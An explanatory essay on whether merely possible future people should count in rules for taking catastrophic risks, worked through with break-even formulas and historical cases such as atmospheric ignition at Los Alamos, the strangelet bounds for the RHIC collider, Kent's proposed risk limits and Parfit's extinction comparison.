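# Do Merely Possible Future People Count in Rules for Taking Catastrophic Risks?

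## Who are merely possible people, and where do they enter a go or no-go rule?

Some decisions carry a small chance of killing every human being. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1999 two groups of physicists examined a similar question about a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, after speculation that it might produce a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Some researchers now think that launching a very capable AI system could carry a much larger risk of human extinction. A go or no-go rule determines when people may take such risks, so it must specify how much risk is tolerable. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, reportedly set his limit at three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent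 (2003) could not trace that figure to any meaningful calculation.

How much risk is tolerable depends on how much a catastrophe would destroy. It would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come after them, who could outnumber the living many times over. Philosophers who study population ethics disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss. Kent counts the missing generations as a cost, then asks "a cost to whom?" He thinks that both they and we would bear it, and concedes that either answer raises difficulties.

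### Present, necessary and merely possible people

A present person is alive at the time of the decision. A necessary person exists, now or later, whichever option the decision-makers choose and however it turns out. A merely possible person will exist under some options or outcomes but never under others. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics?* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have lived a happy life if Lucia and Leo had met and conceived her. They never meet, so Linda never exists, and philosophers dispute whether her life would have made the world better. Arrhenius (2003), in *The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people*, draws a similar distinction, calling people who exist in only one of two outcomes "uniquely realizable" and people who exist in both "nonuniquely realizable."

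A decision about whether to launch an AI system has three possible results: no launch, a successful launch, and a launch that kills everyone soon afterwards.

| Person | No launch | Launch succeeds | Launch kills everyone | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman aged 30 today | Exists | Exists | Exists, dies early | Present, so also necessary |
| A baby due between the decision and the launch | Exists | Exists | Exists, dies early | Necessary |
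| Someone born in 2090 only if there is no launch | Exists | Never exists | Never exists | Merely possible |
| Someone born in 2090 only if the launch succeeds | Never exists | Exists | Never exists | Merely possible |
| Someone born in 2090 unless the launch kills everyone | Exists | Exists | Never exists | Merely possible |

If the launch could not end in extinction, the person in the bottom row would be a necessary person. Because it could, everyone who would be born after the catastrophe is a merely possible person, and the only necessary people are those already alive and a few babies born before the catastrophe. This classification is open to some dispute. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories in the field, describes necessary people as those who exist however the decision is settled, but its cases compare definite states of affairs. A launch is a gamble, and the person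 in the bottom row has some probability of existing under either option. The table uses the stricter definition, on which a necessary person must exist in every outcome.

The bottom row is also much emptier than the two above it, because our choices change who is born. Each of us came from one egg and one sperm cell, and a split-second delay would probably have produced somebody else. A decision that alters daily life across the world will therefore eventually lead to an almost entirely different population. This creates the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a community uses up its natural resources and leaves people two centuries later with much poorer lives. If the community had conserved its resources, other people would have lived instead. The choice seems wrong, yet it is hard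 to name anyone it made worse off.

Extinction differs from other disasters because a smaller share of its harm falls on people who already exist. If a war or pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, many survivors would be injured or bereaved, but survivors would go on having children. Those children would be different individuals from the ones who would otherwise have been born, and there might be fewer of them. An analyst who counted only harm to present people would still catch most of the damage. After extinction there would be no later generations, so the same analyst would miss every life that the disaster prevented.

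Expected deaths, a common measure of risk, leave out merely possible people. The measure multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, and only people who exist can die. Anyone who reports only expected deaths has left merely possible people out, perhaps without meaning to take a side on whether they count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about civilizational collapse, gives a more general formula, in which expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. The analysis adds that this formula "does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future."

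### The break-even risk

Suppose a decision-maker is choosing whether to take a risky step. Let p be the probability that the step ends in catastrophe. Not acting is the baseline and has a value of zero. Success is better than not acting by an amount B, and catastrophe is worse by an amount L, both measured in the same unit, such as years of life.

The step succeeds with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

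(1 − p) × B − p × L

Taking the step beats not taking it when this is greater than zero, that is, when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

Multiplying out the left-hand side and moving the term with p across gives

B > p × (B + L)

and dividing both sides by B + L, which is positive, gives

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which acting and not acting are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If catastrophe would take away four times what success would add, the break-even risk is one in five. At 999 times, it is one in a thousand.

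Each of the two amounts covers two kinds of people. Write B₀ and L₀ for what present people would gain and lose, and B₁ and L₁ for what merely possible people would. (The few necessary people who are not yet alive can go with the present ones.) Let the possible-person weight, w, be a number from 0 to 1 for how much a merely possible person's life counts compared with a present person's. Then

B = B₀ + w × B₁

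L = L₀ + w × L₁

break-even risk = (B₀ + w × B₁) / (B₀ + w × B₁ + L₀ + w × L₁)

If w is 0, merely possible people don't count, and if w is 1, a year of life counts the same whoever lives it. These settings roughly match the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The person-affecting perspective considers the interests of existing people, while the impersonal one includes all the generations that may or may not come to exist.

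Not every theory can be represented by giving merely possible people a weight from 0 to 1. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, points out that many theories treat good and bad lives differently, so that creating a miserable person counts against an option while creating a happy one does not count in its favour. He also calls it an open question how person-affecting views should extend to risky choices, which are the choices a go or no-go rule governs. The weight is therefore crude, and useful mainly for finding out how much the rule's result depends on the dispute.

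### A running example

In the running example, eight billion people are alive, each with 40 years left. A successful launch gives each of them 10 more years, and a failed launch immediately kills everyone. If humanity survives, a trillion (10¹²) more people will live later, for 80 years each. Success doesn't add to their number or improve their lives. Bostrom also uses 40 years in his own launch model, where survivors stand to gain far more. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds.

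| | Gain if the launch succeeds | Loss if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present people | 8 billion × 10 = 80 billion years | 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years |
| A trillion later people | 0 | 1 trillion × 80 = 80,000 billion years |

If only present people count, B is 80 billion years and L is 320 billion, so the break-even risk is 80 / (80 + 320), or 20%. A launch with a 15% chance of killing everyone would then be worth making, although its expected deaths are 1.2 billion.

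If we count the later people at full weight, B stays the same and L rises to 80,320 billion years. The break-even risk becomes 80 / 80,400, or about 0.1%. The tolerable risk has fallen by a factor of about 200, even though the technology is the same.

For weights in between, the formula for the break-even risk reduces to 1 / (5 + 1,000w). A weight of 0.005 halves the break-even risk to 10%, a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 6.7%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to just under 1%. So someone who gives an unborn life a hundredth of the weight of a living person's would accept only a third of the risk that someone who gives it no weight would accept.

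A trillion future lives is a modest guess by the standards of this literature, equal to 10,000 years at today's population. Thornley describes a good future in which Earth supports ten billion people a century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives. If we use that figure instead and give those lives full weight, the break-even risk is about one in a hundred million.

The same calculation shows how extinction differs from a disaster with survivors. Suppose a failed launch killed 99 of every 100 people, but the survivors' descendants eventually numbered the same trillion. Present people would lose 316.8 billion years of life. The later people would be different individuals, but they would lose nothing in total. The break-even risk would be 20.2%, whatever weight merely possible people receive.

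The break-even risk also depends heavily on the zero in the table, which is what later people gain if the launch succeeds. If success also gave each of the trillion later people 10 extra years, the break-even risk at full weight would be about 11% instead of 0.1%. If it gave them 20 extra years, the figure would be 20% at any weight, because later people, like present people, would stand to lose four times what they could gain. And if success led to a second trillion lives that would otherwise never begin, counting merely possible people would raise the break-even risk to about 50%. Counting them lowers the tolerable risk only when the ratio of their possible loss to their possible gain is higher than it is for present people. Someone in favour of a launch could well argue that it is not. Bostrom thinks that a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity against other global threats.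 That would reduce the background extinction risk, the yearly chance that humanity ends from causes other than the launch, and so increase the number of later lives expected if the launch succeeds.

### What the example assumes

The example counts every year of life equally, however good or bad, with w as the only adjustment. It assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a gamble is as good as its average result. It also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to a benefit the further off it is. Bostrom relaxes all of these assumptions when he calculates when to launch. He lets life after a successful launch be better than life before it, lets additional years matter less the more of them a person already has, and applies a yearly discount rate.

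Risk neutrality is hard to defend as a description of how people choose. Under the break-even formula, accepting a coin flip between doubling one's remaining years and dying immediately is as good as declining it, but Bostrom remarks that few people would accept. Kent calls it a basic principle of risk analysis that rational people are normally risk averse, and infers that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Both 20% and 0.1% are therefore upper limits for a risk-averse decision-maker.

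Discounting has a larger and odder effect. At 3% a year, the ten extra years in the running example shrink to less than a third of their value, because they begin only after four decades. The break-even risk for present people alone drops from 20% to about 10%. But the value of later lives shrinks far more. If the population holds steady at eight billion, counting those lives at full weight lowers the break-even risk only from about 10% to about 7%. A discount rate that looks ordinary in economics thus has most of the effect of a very low w, and anyone who applies one to lives has largely decided the question about future people, whatever w they choose. The discount rate also matters in the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to eliminate a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible,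 particularly when the planner discounts the future little and AI makes the economy grow fast.

The example also includes only two options, launching now and never launching. If the developers could wait and make the system safer, launching now might be worse than launching later, even if it is better than never launching.

### Expected value and fixed ceilings

The break-even formula belongs to an expected-value rule, under which the permitted risk rises and falls with the benefit of success. Many industries instead use a fixed ceiling, a probability that the risk must stay below, whatever the benefit. In writing on AI, such a limit is usually called a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe it as simply stating how much risk would be too much. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI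 Safety Frameworks* (2025), these thresholds typically combine a likelihood with a size of harm, such as a number of deaths. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gives the example of aviation, where the US regulator allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants in the discussions behind the article thought such limits would be hard to set for frontier AI.

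An expected-value rule can allow a launch that a risk ceiling forbids, and the reverse. In the running example, counting only present people, a launch with a 5% risk breaks a ceiling of 0.1%, but the expected-value rule allows it because the risk is below the break-even level of 20%. If success instead gave each person only one extra day of life and the risk were 0.05%, the launch would pass the ceiling. The expected-value rule would forbid it, because present people would gain about 22 million years of life in total against an expected loss of 160 million.

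Critics of ceilings argue that no risk is worth taking without some benefit, so a ceiling that ignores benefits is bound to be too cautious. Kent accepts this in part. But he insists that weighing costs against benefits can show only that a risk is justified, and that people who defend an experiment this way have given up claiming that its risk is negligible.

Merely possible people enter an expected-value rule explicitly, through the weight w. They enter a ceiling, if at all, when someone chooses its level. For a given launch, we can calculate the weight that a ceiling implies. In the running example, a ceiling of 0.1% matches the break-even risk at a weight of almost exactly 1, and a ceiling of 1% matches it at a weight of about 0.1. A regulator who chose 1% for this launch would be acting as though an unborn life counted for about a tenth of a living one. But the regulator might have chosen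 1% purely out of risk aversion on behalf of the living, without considering the unborn, so we can't infer the regulator's reasons from the ceiling alone.

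## Did the atomic bomb and collider decisions count unborn generations?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues working on the theory of an atomic bomb at Berkeley that such a bomb might burn the whole atmosphere. The heat from splitting heavy nuclei might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether it could happen. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely."

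### What the ignition calculation showed

Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. This was thirteen months after the first test, although Bethe maintained that the answer had been clear beforehand. A nuclear fire can spread only if the air it reaches gains more energy from fusion than it loses, and very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. The three physicists exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen fuses very easily, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in comments Horgan appends to the interview, notes that losses at one point were only about 1.6 times gains. But the air would have to reach many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, roughly a thousand times the temperature at the centre of the Sun, and no bomb then under consideration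 could heat it that much.

Kent notes that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. Their calculation concerned energy and did not include the number of people at risk.

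Later work strengthened their conclusion. Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars reach 20 million and still take billions of years to burn their hydrogen. He judged existing bombs "safe by enormous margins," but wanted a detailed check before any test of an improved design. In 1975, a radiation physicist revived the fear in the *Bulletin* that a bomb could ignite the air or sea, and the Livermore weapons laboratory studied the problem on modern computers. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that its staff simulated an ocean with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most readily. The reaction died out, and he called a self-sustaining one in air or sea "completely impossible."

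### Compton's three in a million

The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it at length. In Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." She also reports that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the remark about the Nazis, read literally, rules out any risk at all. AI researchers have since named a proposed safety measure, the "Compton constant," after him.

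Bethe did not believe that Compton had calculated the number. When Kent asked him in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large." He thought that LA-602 settled the matter and could not yield a probability, because no plausible event could create the conditions for ignition. In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's. Bethe's own statements had become firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely." About thirty years later he wrote that it was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. Wellerstein suspects that by the time of the interview Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

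Even if the figure of three in a million was invented, it could indicate how much risk Compton thought he could accept. Kent reasons that Compton would have corrected Buck if she had misreported him, because she had in effect described him as gambling with humanity's future. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. Kent therefore infers that Compton thought three in a million was roughly the highest actual risk the wartime project could justify.

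We don't know whose lives Compton had in mind. The passages that Inside Science quotes contain no count of present or future lives. "Mankind" might include later generations, but someone thinking only of the living could also prefer that they be enslaved rather than killed.

Under the break-even formula, Compton's limit of three in a million implies that extinction would destroy about 333,000 times as much as the bomb would gain. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so if only they count, the limit allows roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A bomb could save that many lives by shortening a world war by a few days. If we also give full weight to the 10¹⁷ later lives that Kent posits in his own calculation, the same limit allows an expected loss of 300 billion lives, more than a hundred times the 1945 population. Compton's figure is therefore easier to defend if only the living count. But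 Nautilus attributes the decision to press on to the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Compton may have thought that preventing this would benefit later generations too. And if Bethe was right about where the number came from, Compton probably never did such a calculation.

### The risk bounds for the Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek was responding to fears about the machine in 1999 when he mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, that such collisions might produce strangelets. These hypothetical clumps of matter contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible," but the press took up the idea.

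A disaster would require several unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable, some strangelets would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one that survived long enough to come nearly to rest. It would then attract and absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), the planet would end up as a sphere about 100 metres across. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the early steps convincing.

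Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked a committee that included Wilczek to gather the safety arguments into one report, published as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. Both groups gave theoretical arguments and then looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years in collisions similar to those at RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

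The comparison has a weakness. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies on at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it stopped in lunar rock. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The CERN physicists calculated that, on this reasoning, the Moon's survival would limit the risk of destroying the Earth over five years only to about one in a thousand, so they turned to collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would then blow up. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often.

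Kent gives the resulting bounds for the collider's planned ten-year run. At its upper limit, each bound implies the following expected deaths in a population of six billion.

| Group and assumptions | Risk over ten years is below | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
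| CERN, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| CERN, slow destruction | 2 in a million | Depends on the population at the time |

The last row covers a strangelet that would consume the Earth at some point in the next billion years. In most such cases, everyone alive in 1999 would have died of other causes long before. A person who cared only about present people could have ignored this scenario, yet the CERN physicists gave it a separate bound. Of the figures Kent discusses, that bound is the closest to a sign of concern for later generations.

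Neither group set a tolerable level of risk before doing its calculations. In their first version, the Brookhaven authors derived bounds ten times weaker than those in the table and wrote that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and added, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit." They also declined to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. Kent understood that the US government had by then authorized the experiments partly because of the first version, which relied on the probability alone and did not specify whether the loss included unborn generations.

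### Bounds, estimates and 120 expected deaths

All these figures are upper bounds on the probability of disaster, not estimates of it. The true risk could be anywhere below them, and Kent stresses that it would be exactly zero if current physics is right. Compton's reported figure, by contrast, was an estimate, though it had no basis. People easily confuse the two. For example, Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* says that Brookhaven scientists estimated a 1 in 500,000 chance that the collider would create Earth-destroying strangelets, but that number matches the committee's intermediate bound.

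A bound may also rest on weaker evidence than it appears to. Suppose the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth. On the Brookhaven authors' original, most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. If the collider's chance of destroying the Earth is instead 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous lunar strangelets drops to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a high risk but is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10,000. Kent suspects that the Brookhaven authors missed this when they wrote of a comfortable margin. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he points out that the lunar case most like the collider gives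 no useful bound.

When a bound is the only reassurance on offer, Kent asks whether we would go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound allows. For the CERN group's main figure, that means

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

By his argument from risk aversion, this is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill that many, and he guesses that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths at about ten or fewer. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk must be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound on the risk by the world's population.

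The calculation shows that the bound alone could not establish that the risk was negligible. It does not show that the collider would kill 120 people, or anyone. Because the calculation includes only people alive at the time, the objection to relying on the bound holds however much weight we give merely possible people.

### From a radiation rule to 10⁻²²

Kent next looked for an existing safety policy to compare with the collider. He chose the rules of the UK National Radiological Protection Board for sites that store solid nuclear waste. The board required the yearly risk of serious health effects to stay below 10⁻⁵ and asked operators to keep reducing it until it fell below 10⁻⁶. It also set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These limits protect the people most exposed to a site, usually between a few and a few hundred, and Kent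 takes a typical accident to kill about five. The tolerated loss is then

10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

Dividing by the world's population gives the yearly risk of killing everyone that would produce the same expected deaths:

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵

Kent concludes that an acceptable risk must be much smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The CERN group's main bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times that figure.

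To include later generations, he supposes that about 10¹⁰ people live at any time, that each lives 100 years, and that humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is ten million times the number of people alive at once, so he divides the limit by ten million:

10⁻¹⁵ / 10⁷ = 10⁻²² a year

Kent calls the calculation crude. He leaves out settlement of other planets, which would increase the number of future lives, but he also assumes that humanity survives every other threat. With a background extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more years. There would then be about 10¹² future lives, and the limit would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

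If each possible person has weight w, Kent's limit becomes approximately 10⁻¹⁵ / (1 + 10⁷w). A weight of one in ten million halves the limit, and a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 10⁻²⁰. Unless the weight is almost zero, people alive today hardly affect the limit. A post on collider risk at Oxford's Practical Ethics blog makes the related point that placing such a high value on human survival would tend to overshadow any concern for individuals.

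### Does the radiation rule support either step?

The step from five people to six billion is less secure than the arithmetic makes it look. By Kent's own description, the board's limits are the same whether a site endangers three people or three hundred, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would be a hundred times stricter for the larger group. The board's figure looks more like a limit on each exposed person's risk, which would still be 10⁻⁶ if the whole world were exposed. Kent's limit falls as the number of victims rises because he assumes that a million deaths are at least a million times as bad as one. Many people will accept that premise, but they would be adding it to the board's policy.

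Kent cites the board again to justify counting later generations. Its guidelines protect people living at any time in the future at least as much as people alive now. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for a very long time, and the guidelines prevent an operator from treating a leak as less serious just because the people it poisons will live in the distant future.

That supports only part of what Kent needs. The board protects people who will live near the waste and could be made ill by a leak. Their identities may well depend on whether anyone builds the site, so many of them are merely possible people in the strict sense. But the board is concerned with what happens to them if they exist. It does not ask operators to ensure that they exist, and a site that led local couples to have fewer children would break none of the limits Kent describes. Similarly, a fire code protects all future tenants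 of a building equally without requiring anyone to build it.

If a collider destroyed the Earth, no later generation would be left for the board to protect. The loss that Kent multiplies by ten million consists of lives that never begin, and one can give those lives no weight while still protecting everyone who does live equally. Person-affecting and impersonal views can both accept the board's principle in full, so it favours neither. It does count against discounting harm merely because it happens later.

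Kent also values later lives for a reason that does not depend on the board. He thinks our lives have value largely because they belong to an ongoing human history. Anyone who agrees has reason to think extinction is much worse than the deaths it causes. But if the loss is the end of that history, it happens once, and it is unclear why it should grow in proportion to the number of people who would have taken part. The figure of 10⁻²² depends on counting a separate loss for each missing person. Kent suggests readers test their view by comparing the death of everyone with the death of almost everyone, and he expects those who see no great difference to reject his limit.

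### Benefits, strictness and asteroids

Some critics told Kent that he had left out the benefits of research. He replied that his figure of 120 deaths already allows for them, because people would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives even for the knowledge the collider might bring. He conceded that the objection is stronger against his stricter limits. An experiment might unforeseeably lead to a discovery that saved or enabled a great many future lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. An unforeseen harm is also possible. In the terms of the running example, anyone who counts merely possible people must estimate not only L₁ but also B₁, what those people could gain, and for basic research any estimate of B₁ is close to guesswork.

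Other critics thought the limits impossibly strict, since applying them everywhere might halt much ordinary activity. Kent warned against giving up so early. He argued that more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the collider risk a great deal, and that a policy that proved unworkable could be revised. He accepted that some interesting experiments would have to wait or never take place. Others objected that people care about more than survival and often take risks for pleasure. Kent replied that survival is more widely accepted than any other value as a basis for public policy.

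Some people inside the laboratories supported the comparison with asteroids, and a Brookhaven memo of February 2000 discusses it. Kent puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid striking Earth at about 10⁻⁸ a year, and the resulting chance of human extinction at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Under the "asteroid test," an artificial extinction risk is acceptable below about 10⁻⁹ a year. The CERN group's main bound is twice that threshold. A stricter version of the test requires the artificial risk to be very small compared with the natural one.

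The weight given to possible people cancels out when the asteroid test compares a strangelet with an asteroid, because both would destroy the same future. It still affects whether the added risk is tolerable. A risk of 10⁻⁹ a year means six expected deaths a year in a population of six billion, but a hundred million expected lives lost if Kent's 10¹⁷ later lives count in full.

Kent rejects the test for a different reason. An unavoidable danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one. He observes that everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not use that as an excuse. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, since governments can look for ways to deflect asteroids. Parson puts the expected toll from impacts of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest ones, which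 is a reason to spend money on reducing that danger rather than to worry less about colliders.

### Posner's price for human extinction

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, attempted the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Kent's critics wanted. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covers asteroids, colliders, climate change and bioterrorism. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile reviewer at Mises Daily mocked this figure as an absurd result of pricing something that has no price.

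According to The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Posner drew on work by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy to put a money value on small risks of death. They asked how much income people will give up to reduce their own chance of dying, for example by taking a lower-paid police job on a safer beat. The method does not apply directly to merely possible people, who make no such choices. An analyst who wants to include them must add a value from some other source.

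We can't tell from the $600 trillion total whether Posner included a sum for future generations, but the total limits how large that sum could have been. Divided among six billion living people, it comes to $100,000 each. Reason reports that he used $7 million for each American life in a bioterrorism example and less for foreign lives. Divided among Kent's 10¹⁷ later lives, the total comes to less than a cent each. Even if Posner had valued a living person at only $1,000, the remainder would value each later life at no more than about six millionths of a living person's. He may have expected far fewer later people, or discounted them heavily. Either way, his total is closer to a count of living people alone than to one that fully includes Kent's future generations.

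The Harvard Crimson converts Posner's reasoning into 600 expected deaths over a decade, or a risk of one in ten million for a population of six billion. This calculation counts only the living. The Harvard physicists its reporter consulted rejected the premise. One of them, Gary Feldman, told the Crimson that risk-benefit analysis "is only useful if the risk is non-zero." Parson agreed that all four dangers deserve more attention, but thought Posner had developed his method in too little detail, applied it unevenly and did not address some fundamental problems.

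### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Feldman's reply assumes that the physics is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens to a tiny probability once we admit that the argument for it may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

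Such error rates are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of biomedical papers by Cokol, Iossifov and others, whose statistical model implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may do better, but they also make serious mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out atmospheric ignition, exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. That mistake does not make ignition likely, since LA-602 and the later checks allowed wide margins, but it is a reason to be wary of calling ignition "simply impossible".

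The CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far above the bound on the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would find a surviving Earth and Moon even in a universe where such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, though Ord and colleagues note that the correction depends on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

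Independent arguments strengthen a safety case because all of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, physicists argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, that a stable one would probably keep an electric charge and so have noticeable effects in nature, and that an uncharged one would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that we can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this much stronger than a single argument, but not enough to settle the question. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without further argument.

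One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible way for an action to end the world, not acting is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out.

They also recognize that the loss of all future generations may be the greatest part of the harm, but they leave its size for others to assess. Their argument only requires that the destruction of the Earth be at least as bad as the deaths of the 6.5 billion people then alive. Kent's verdict on the collider depends little on whether unborn generations count. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, meeting his limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which leaves those generations out, would require the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 10⁻¹¹. Counting them at full weight would lower that threshold to 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could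 defend either number with much confidence, so the safety case falls short of Kent's standard even if merely possible people count for nothing.

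## Is killing everyone much worse than killing almost everyone?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked where the larger difference lies. He thought most people would place it between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the 99% war and extinction is "very much greater," in a passage quoted in Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* Kent later gave his readers a similar comparison to test his collider limit.

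Parfit's reason was that nearly all of human history could still lie ahead, since civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. Survivors of the 99% war might rebuild and continue that history. Parfit thought two groups would have reason to agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that later people would have had. Others care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, where the highest achievements would probably come in later centuries. Coghlan stresses moral philosophy, where Parfit expected the most progress because religious assumptions had held it back for so long.

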